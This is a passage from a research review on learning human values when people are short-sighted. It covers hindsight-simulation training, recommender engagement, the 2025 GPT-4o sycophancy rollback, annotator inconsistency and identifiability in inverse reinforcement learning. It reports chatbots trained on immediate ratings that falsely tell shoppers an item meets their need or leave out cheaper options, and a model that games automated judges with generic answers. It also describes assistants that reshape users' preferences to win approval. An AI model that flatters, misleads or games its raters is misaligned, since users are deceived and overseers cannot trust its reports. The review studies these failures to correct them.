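Opinions about desires can also conflict with each other. Armstrong retells a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would not want an option they reject to affect their choice like this. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy is happy to let the largest slice affect the choice. Armstrong therefore allows preferences about preferences about preferences, up to a fixed level, and lets the higher levels overrule the lower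 ones. He admits that this is crude. A wish to stop procrastinating is good, but perhaps not if it also makes a person less imaginative.

The main difficulty is that the AI can shape people's answers by choosing the questions. A person might say yes both to "Do you want more self-control?" and to "Do you want to worry less about food?" One safeguard is to use only evidence that the AI could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But people rarely state their higher-level preferences (preferences about their own preferences) unprompted, so the AI would have to infer what they would have endorsed if asked, which again depends on the questions it chooses. Armstrong recommends staying close to the higher-level preferences that people feel most strongly.

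### Hindsight simulation

Researchers have gone furthest in testing the simplest version of the view, which is to ask people what they think after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that people in standard RLHF rate a chatbot's advice straight away, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence this guess. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making them too optimistic.

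Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate simulation predicts

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user decides after each conversation with a chatbot and what happens next. The rater sees this outcome before giving feedback, and the chatbot is trained on that feedback. The simulation can be wrong, but the chatbot cannot change the predicted outcome by flattering the user, as long as the simulator does not see the conversation when it makes that prediction.

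The simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that when it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards are per step. If rewards vary by at most 1 and γ is 0.9, fifty steps leave a possible error of about 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the same fifty steps leave a possible error of about 60, and it takes roughly 760 steps to reduce it to 0.05. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who care most about the distant future.

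Liang and colleagues trained two small language models on simulated tasks in which they advised customers who were shopping, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. Each customer had one firm requirement and three options, but only the chatbot could see the full details. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the sets were 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the cheapest, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said the cheapest set was 8K, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

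A customer's utility was −1 for buying an item that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the $1,860 television would score 0.77. A larger language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator, and produced 11,000 comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, one of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised average utility to 0.18.

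Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of people, so they compared its judgements with human ones. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, its judgement of which shop was preferable matched the human majority's. This is reassuring, although ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of only about 70%.

In the user study, two hundred people each used one of two shopping chatbots. They received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Afterward, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item.

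| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The differences in the other three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Training on the shopping task also improved scores on separate tests of truthfulness, while training on immediate ratings mostly lowered them.

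The study provides strong evidence about false expectations but little about short-sightedness. Participants learned the outcome within minutes, and it concerned a requirement the researchers had given them. Nobody had to weigh an immediate pleasure against a much later benefit.

Liang and colleagues' definition of utility also includes a discount factor. Suppose the simulation correctly predicts everything that follows dinner and sweets, but the learner values these futures with the child's own factor of 0.2. Dinner is still worth 1.8 and sweets 3, because RLHS corrects what a person expects to happen without changing how little weight they give to later outcomes.

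Asking the child afterwards might help more, since the later benefit would no longer be in the future. If the child counted both periods in full, dinner would be worth 5 and the alternative 3. But hindsight could have the opposite bias. If the child multiplied past pleasure by 0.2 because it had faded, a birthday treat worth 10 at the time would count for only 2, while dinner would count for 0.2 × 1 + 4 = 4.2. The child would wish they had eaten dinner, although the treat was worth twice as much overall.

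### Asking real users again later

Simulation avoids the wait for real consequences, but some consequences arrive soon enough to study. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when they open an email on a similar topic, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. The email only suggests that the person may have acted on the advice.

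Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, while clarity ratings fell in 29 cases and never rose. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned it had been repealed. Another raised their ratings after checking the answer against research papers.

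These results are only suggestive. If the 40 changes in trust were independent, a split of 32 to 8 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the reported p-value is 0.045, so the changes probably came from a few people. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also tested five kinds of rating, and a standard correction would remove the one significant result. They don't say which of a person's two ratings is correct. Most of the conversations were about homework, where two days may be long enough to discover a mistake, but that is far too short to discover what years of eating sweets do to someone's health.

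Other work from 2026 argues for looking beyond ratings altogether. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) examines possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotional well-being, and sense of agency and identity. *Position* (2026) points out that well-being sometimes requires an assistant to disagree with people or make them uncomfortable. In Gabriel's terms, both papers move the target from preferences towards interests. An assistant that served people's interests might have to disappoint someone who, even after reflection, wanted more reassurance.

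### Setting the discount factor by choice

Instead of inferring how much people care about the future, a society could decide how much an AI should care. A forum user writing as Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, proposes a framework called Time × Scope, which would have an AI maximise

U = Σ δᵗ × wᵢ × vᵢ(t),

where the sum runs over times t and groups i. Here δ is the discount factor, vᵢ(t) measures how well group i fares at time t, and wᵢ is the weight of that group's welfare. An expert assembly would set ranges for δ and the weights, human feedback would adjust them, and fixed constitutional rules would limit both.

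The post uses the example of a hydroelectric dam. With δ at 0.9, a weight of 1 for oneself and 0.2 for distant others, the AI recommends building the dam for the cheap energy and jobs. With a longer horizon and a broader scope, it recommends against building because of the harm to wildlife and future generations. The post does not quantify these effects, but invented numbers can show how the two settings interact. Suppose the dam brings local people 100 units of benefit now and does 300 units of damage to distant people in twenty years.

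| | Distant people's weight 0.2 | Distant people's weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | Damage counts as 7: build | Damage counts as 36: build |
| δ = 0.99 | Damage counts as 49: build | Damage counts as 245: don't build |

Here, a patient AI that cares little about distant people builds the dam, and so does an impatient AI that cares about everyone.

The weights in this framework determine whose welfare counts, unlike those in the previous view, which determine whose choices count as evidence. A newborn could have a full welfare weight without having made any choices. A doctor's opinion could strongly influence the estimate of what is good for a patient, even though the doctor's welfare counts no more than the patient's. The framework does not replace value learning, because the AI still needs to know how good dinner is for the child. If it inferred this from children's choices using the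 wrong discount factor, setting δ correctly afterwards would not fix the estimate.

Beyond Singularity allows its discount factor, δ, to be greater than 1 to compensate for human impatience. At 1.01, an effect 500 years away counts about 145 times as much as the same effect today. When a commenter raised the problem of uncertainty, the author suggested multiplying each effect by a confidence term that shrinks with time, such as e^(−kt). This helps, but it works exactly like a second discount factor, so with k at 0.02, a δ of 1.01 becomes an effective factor of about 0.99. The proposal's advantage is that people can see and debate these numbers. However, it also uses continuous human feedback to adjust δ, which could bring back the short-sightedness it was meant to correct, and the author lists drift towards populism among the risks.

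### Effects that nobody is there to judge

Hindsight can correct a choice only if someone finds out what happened. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only one suitable model, at $950, and left out another at $770. The simulated hindsight covered only the item the customer bought, so the customer had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals all the hindsight information, but real customers rarely get that.

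A more serious limit is that the dead cannot give ratings. Suppose ten people take a short cut across a frozen lake. Nine save a little time, worth 1 each, and one drowns, a loss of 100. All nine survivors approve of the short cut, although the average result is −9.1. People not yet born also cannot rate today's climate decisions.

A simulation can partly answer this objection by showing living raters what would happen to other people. But the raters then judge on someone else's behalf, and may care less about a flood in 2150 than the people in it would. Gabriel similarly suggests that living people's concern for their descendants probably weakens with distance, so he would rather base the claims of future people on their own moral importance than on anyone's preferences.

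### When the simulated future is wrong

Liang and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that simulators make mistakes. When they used the chatbot's own smaller model as the simulator, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. In these tasks, though, the outcome depended on a few listed features of a product, and nobody has such a list for the effects of a childhood diet.

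The chatbot can still learn to exploit errors already in the simulator, even though it cannot induce new ones. If a simulator never predicts tooth decay, raters will see happy children with sweets, and training will favour sweets. More training would only strengthen this tendency.

Simulated people can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) warns that a description of a user may look reasonable and still fail to reproduce how the user behaves. Its remedy is to simulate the user's conversation, compare the result with the real one, and revise the description. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a model trained to imitate people could raise its score by giving short, generic answers, because the automated judges deducted points for mistakes and such answers contained fewer claims to check. The paper recommends monitoring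 the model's behaviour during training as well as its score. Comparisons with real people can improve a simulator's predictions about the next conversation, but they can't test its predictions about the next thirty years until those years have passed.

### Approval that the system has produced

Even a perfect simulation leaves a deeper problem, because people's experiences can change what they approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

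The same could happen with a child's meals. Suppose a child raised on dinners comes to value dinner at 5 and sweets at 3, while a child raised on sweets comes to value sweets at 6 and dinner at 2. Each approves of their upbringing, and a system that aims for the highest later approval will serve sweets.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. They call judging everything by the person's final preferences a "carte blanche" for influence. In their example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once an AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If only his final opinion counts, the AI should convert him at once. They also point out that the same ratings can describe influence that seems good, such as a teacher's encouragement winning over a boy who hates piano practice.

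Relying on the person's earlier judgement doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would keep him writing and miserable. Carroll and colleagues place extrapolated volition among the rules that treat one set of preferences as correct. They have no objection if the designer picks the right set, but picking it requires a moral judgement, and pursuing those preferences can still change the person so that they come to oppose them.

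One reply is to use the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. This prevents the AI from manufacturing approval, but it gives up the chance to help people become better than they otherwise would. It is also hard to apply to children, whose tastes depend on what somebody decides to feed them.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the AI's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The AI may then influence people, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would regret. This rule may leave the AI unable to do anything. It could never show Bob a conspiracy theory, which seems right, but if doing nothing leaves the child with sweets, it couldn't serve dinner either, because the child of today prefers sweets.

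A designer could also ask what caused a change of mind. The participant who came to trust ChatGPT less had learned a fact, that the policy had been repealed, and would presumably want it to count. Bob had merely spent time with conspiracy theories. Many cases fall between these two, including most of the ways parents teach children to like vegetables. To sort them, the designer needs a view about which influences are legitimate. The designer cannot rely on the person's approval alone for this, because the influence may have produced that approval.

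## Do systems trained on people's choices take on their short sight?

In simulations where researchers make people short-sighted, a learner that overestimates their foresight gets their values wrong. Showing that a real system has taken on its users' short sight requires evidence of three things: (1) people choose against what they say they want, (2) the system learns those choices and acts on them, and (3) people choose this way because they give later effects too little weight, not because they enjoy flattery, act from habit or answer carelessly. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for all three.

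Recommender systems, which decide what people see on social media and video sites, learn from the choices of very large populations. Their designers often assume that those choices reflect what people want.

### How longer visits can bring smaller benefits

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest emptying a bowl of potato crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so advertising revenue does not cause its mistake.

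A user in the model looks at one item after another. Part of the user is impulsive and part looks ahead. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, an item appeals to the impulsive part, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the forward-looking part decides. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Each item is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and it always takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average,

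items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the scrolling that continues after the user would rather have left, which makes the visit longer but less worthwhile. With invented values of 2 for v and 1 for W, the results are:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
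|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only the length of a visit cannot tell the last two rows apart. If it makes the content in the third row any harder to stop consuming, the user's forward-looking part expects any visit to be a net loss, and the user quits. Engagement would rise steadily and then drop to zero.

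Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. The net benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and the user views about six items. Up to that point, longer visits are a sign of happier users. If a platform kept lengthening visits, the net benefit would fall to zero at about 14.5 items.

The model explains how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but it contains no data. It also treats the preferences of the user's forward-looking part as the real ones, a step Infante and colleagues object to. Impulsiveness also differs somewhat from short sight, because a user who scrolls on without thinking has not weighed anything, rather than giving later harm too little weight.

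Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a similar problem in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. Each day, a recommender picked one of 1,000 videos for a user. The user's chance of finishing it depended on both how well it matched their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliff-hangers, worked on them. Only the match with their preferences benefited the user.

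In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender with full information about the user, built to maximise viewing, got 77% of its videos watched, but the user's average reward was about −2.4, where zero is the value of doing something else. A recommender that picked the video the user would like best got only 46% watched, with an average reward of about 3. The most telling result came from a third recommender, also built to maximise viewing, that started with information only about the user's preferences. It served users less and less well as it learned from their viewing which tricks worked. Whether users ended up below zero depends on the value assigned to the alternative activities, but the gap between the recommenders does not. However, the simulated users chose badly because they fell for tricks, not because they neglected delayed effects, which the model doesn't include.

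### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's recommender in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting what a user would do with them, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

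| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want more tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Users want more tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which counts against the idea that engagement ranking generally gives people what they do not want. For political tweets, however, they preferred a plain list of recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So on politics, a real system seems to have followed people's behaviour rather than their stated preferences, though the difference was small.

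The experiment cannot show why people engage with political tweets they don't want. Someone who replies to an infuriating tweet may be enjoying the argument, or may feel that a false claim needs an answer. Participants also gave their opinions right after reading, before any later effects, so their answers may have been short-sighted too.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had seen, putting the ones they said they wanted at the top. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. There may have been few polite tweets from the other side among only twenty, but the result is a reason not to treat quick survey answers as considered judgement.

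### How much screen time people would rather avoid

The best evidence that short sight affects people's choices on these platforms comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through social media advertisements in 2020. An app on the participants' phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to separate habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, from self-control problems, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

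To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set their own daily time limits, with any change taking effect the next day. Of this group, 78% chose limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which people content with their screen time would have no reason to do.

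Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model where apps turn out to be more tempting than people expect when they plan. Extra use today also strengthens the habit, so the long-run effect of temptation is larger than the 22 minutes that limits removed. In the model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. A recommender that treated time as a measure of value would therefore count about 45% more use than these people would have had without such problems (1 / 0.69 = 1.45).

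Another result is even closer to short sight as this report defines it, because participants knew about a later effect and mostly ignored it when choosing. They learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. They accurately predicted the payments' lasting effects, so they knew that using the apps less now would make them want the apps less later. Someone who took this into account would have started cutting down early, to make the payments easier to earn. Participants cut down early by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for such a person, and possibly not at all.

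The 31% is an average, and the effect varies widely between people. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A system that learns from minutes of use gives extra weight to heavy users, much as pooled training gives extra weight to prolific annotators.

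People benefit from the apps even though they overuse them. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. A learner would correctly conclude from people's behaviour that they value social media, but it would overestimate how much.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. It is also unclear how much people benefited from following their plans. Those who were paid to cut down reported better concentration, but neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety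 or depression after a few weeks. Allcott and colleagues studied only users and did not test whether any recommender had learned from the overuse.

### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

Language models learn from people's choices differently, through ratings and comparisons of answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

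OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs data score the flattering answer 3 points higher, training favours flattery once the thumbs data have more than 40% of the combined weight.

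Testing before the release did not prevent the problem. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. "Short-term" here describes when OpenAI collected the feedback, not how much the raters cared about the future, so the post doesn't show that short-sighted raters produced a short-sighted model. A person whose bad business plan gets praise may give a thumbs-up out of short sight, because the praise is pleasant and the eventual loss seems far away, or simply because they believe the praise. The misled shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study made the second kind of mistake, and hindsight corrected it.

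The episode is good evidence that users' immediate approval can favor a model its makers later regret releasing. It is weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither post compares the model with a version trained without those ratings.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in a 2026 conference paper, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that some feedback may not express any preference, short-sighted or otherwise. They searched two collections of human ratings for cases where the same person had scored two very similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

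In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, 19.9% of these pairs were inconsistent. One annotator saw the same greeting in reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 35.7% were inconsistent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

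The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of the seven pairs of requests behind it differed in meaning, and one request in each of those four deserved a higher score. For the three pairs whose requests meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies were partly systematic, so a larger sample would not fully cancel them out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates most requests close to 100 has less room to vary. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would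 produce a better reward model.

None of this is evidence of short sight, because a greeting has no later effects to neglect, and someone with no settled opinion of it isn't undervaluing the future. But unstable ratings could also explain why a model trained on feedback behaves in ways people would not endorse, and learning each annotator's discount factor would not make the ratings stable.

### How language models discount the future

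In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the models' own preferences about time. They had models choose repeatedly between $1,000 now and another amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values money a year away at half its face value.

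GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting and fitted a constant discount factor poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better. The main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Since people also tend to discount hyperbolically, the models seem to have learned this pattern from people.

But a hyperbolic curve need not be steep. Suppose two people both value money a year away at half its face value. The one who discounts by a constant factor each year values money five years away at about 3% of its face value, while the one who discounts hyperbolically values it at about 17%. Mazeika and colleagues accordingly read their result as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also produces the changes of mind that Evans and colleagues modelled, so the result offers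 some support to both sides.

The experiment also does not show where the models' discounting comes from. They may have learned it from human feedback, or from the text they were trained on before that. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this earlier text explains why the preferences of large models are similar in general. Comparing a model's discounting before and after training on feedback would help to separate the two sources. Researchers could also check whether these choices predict the advice a model gives, since a model that prefers $1,000 now might still tell a user to save for retirement.

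### An experiment that would settle the question

The studies of real people and real systems cover different parts of the problem.

| Source | Do people choose against their stated preferences or plans? | Did a system learn this from them? | Is short sight the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Yes, for political tweets | Probably | Not tested |
| Allcott and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Largely, with habit measured separately |
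| OpenAI | Probably, since users liked a model later withdrawn | Probably, along with other changes | Unclear; flattery is enough to explain it |
| *Position* | Not tested; many ratings are unstable | Not tested | No sign of it |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Not tested | Human-like discounting, source unknown | Not tested |

The literature lacks a study that measures people's foresight and then tests whether a system trained on their choices takes it on. This is easy to do in simulation. With real people, researchers could measure discount factors using delayed payments, then train one copy of a model on feedback from patient people and another on feedback from impatient people. But the two groups might also differ in age, income or taste, and any of these could explain a difference between the copies.

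A better design would vary when people expect the consequences. Raters could compare two revision plans for an exam, one pleasant to follow and the other harder but more effective. A random half would choose a plan to start tonight, and the rest would choose one to start next month. Measuring each rater's discount factor beforehand would show whether impatient raters respond most to the timing. Both plans should be equally accurate and equally complimentary, so that flattery does not affect the choice, and raters should see some pairs twice to measure their consistency. If starting tonight lowered the share of people choosing the harder plan from 60% to 50%, about 385 independent comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

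The researchers would then train identical copies of a model on the two sets of ratings and test them on new subjects, such as diet or savings. If short sight carries over, the copy trained on the "tonight" ratings should recommend the easier option more often. Training on a mix of the ratings should produce behaviour in between, depending on the proportions. Random error could not produce a complete reversal, because it only moves choices towards an even split.

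A similar test would work for recommender systems. A platform could offer self-set time limits to a random half of its users, train one ranking algorithm on their behaviour and another on everyone else's, and show new users the results of both. Those new users would say beforehand what they hoped to see, and afterwards which results they preferred. Training another pair only on people who had just joined, before they formed a habit, would help show how much of any difference was due to habit. If the algorithms made nearly the same recommendations, designers would have less reason to worry about their users' discount factors and more reason to work on flattery and unstable ratings.

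## Can choices show whether a person is short-sighted or prefers the present?

A child who picks sweets may give dinner's later benefit too little weight, or may get less out of dinner. As the earlier equations showed, choices between sweets and one kind of dinner reveal only the discount factor multiplied by the later benefit, which is 3.6 for the parents and 0.8 for the children. Discount factors of 0.6 for the parents and 0.13 for the children, with a later benefit of 6 for both, fit these products as well as the true figures do.

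Suppose the family adds a slower dinner that tastes the same and does the same good, but only after two periods. The parents' product falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, and they choose the slower dinner over sweets 78% of the time. The new product is 0.9 times the earlier one, so their discount factor is 0.9 and the benefit is 4. If their discount factor were 0.6 and the benefit 6, the product would fall to 2.16, and they would choose the slower dinner 54% of the time.

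The slower dinner also separates two kinds of children who behave identically when offered the ordinary one.

| | Discounts heavily | Gains less from dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Later benefit | 4 | 0.89 |
| Product after one period | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product after two periods | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Chance of choosing the slower dinner | 14% | 22% |

If the learner counts later benefits in full, the first child should get dinner, which is worth 5 in total, while sweets are worth 3. The second child should get sweets, because dinner is worth only 1.89 to that child.

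The test needs a lot of data when people discount heavily. With a thousand choices about each dinner, the standard error of the estimated benefit would be about 0.2 for a parent but 2.4 for the first child, whose choices barely respond to the benefit.

It also assumes that the two dinners differ only in timing, that the person chooses noisy-rationally with the same discount factor for every period, and that the learner knows the rationality coefficient and what each meal is worth when eaten. A learner that didn't know the coefficient would need a third delay.

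### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong show that without such assumptions, a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward function. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person in more situations does not remove this ambiguity, since the learner is already given what the person would do in every situation.

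A learner cannot rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour just by preferring simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum because each needs only that description and a few extra instructions. A child who eats sweets might want nothing at all and act mechanically, might want exactly what they do at each moment and never look ahead, or might hate everything they do and always pick the worst option.

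Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A child who likes sweets and chooses well behaves identically to one who dislikes sweets and chooses as badly as possible, and describing the second child takes only slightly more code.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, as the last step of the argument, that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in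 which the right explanation is very short. But they would already need to know the right explanation to design that language.

The theorem is less discouraging if the learner can rule out most planners in advance. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the work, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) discuss Evans and colleagues' model of people walking to lunch. They find it unsurprising that the model worked, because it considered only six kinds of planner, none of which tried to do badly. Even then, some of its conclusions were of the form "either this person is very erratic or this person is naive", which narrows the possible combinations of planner and values but doesn't determine either.

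Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that, under suitable restrictions, a learner can recover a person's preferences even from flawed decisions. For example, a doctor might treat patients for a heart attack whenever the probability of one exceeds some threshold. The threshold reveals how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. A doctor who ignores some of the test results will make worse decisions, but a learner that knows which results the doctor ignores can still recover this trade-off exactly. Under further conditions, it can do so even without knowing which results the doctor ignores. These are single decisions with no delayed rewards, so the result does not show how to recover a discount factor.

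Mindermann and Armstrong call the necessary assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as reasonable and cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests they already share some of these assumptions.

### What a known discount factor adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make much stronger assumptions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the person is noisily rational and has a constant discount factor, and that the learner knows both this factor and the rationality coefficient. Even then, one person's behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify their values.

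The reason is partly a matter of counting. In ten situations with two options each, a reward function contains twenty numbers. The learner observes only ten independent probabilities, because the chances of choosing the two options always add up to one. That leaves ten numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits has the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) × ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation),

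where π(a|s) is the chance of choosing option a in situation s, β is the rationality coefficient and γ is the discount factor. The function v says how good each situation is for the person, including everything that follows. Any v at all gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly.

The dinner example avoided this problem by fixing dinner's immediate value at 1. Suppose the learner knows the child's discount factor but not how much the child enjoys dinner. It can then infer only that

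immediate value + 0.2 × later benefit = 1.8.

Dinner might be worth 1 now and 4 later, or 1.6 now and 1 later. Counted in full, the first dinner is better than sweets and the second is worse. A parent with the same values supplies another equation:

immediate value + 0.9 × later benefit = 4.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.7 × later benefit = 2.8, so the later benefit is 4 and the immediate value is 1. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people share a reward function but have different known discount factors, or face different environments, their behaviour usually determines the reward function up to a constant. If no shared reward function fits, the learner has made a wrong assumption, perhaps that the two people want the same things.

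The calculation is less reliable when the two people's factors are close. If the factors were 0.85 and 0.9, an error of 0.1 in either total would change the estimated benefit by 2.

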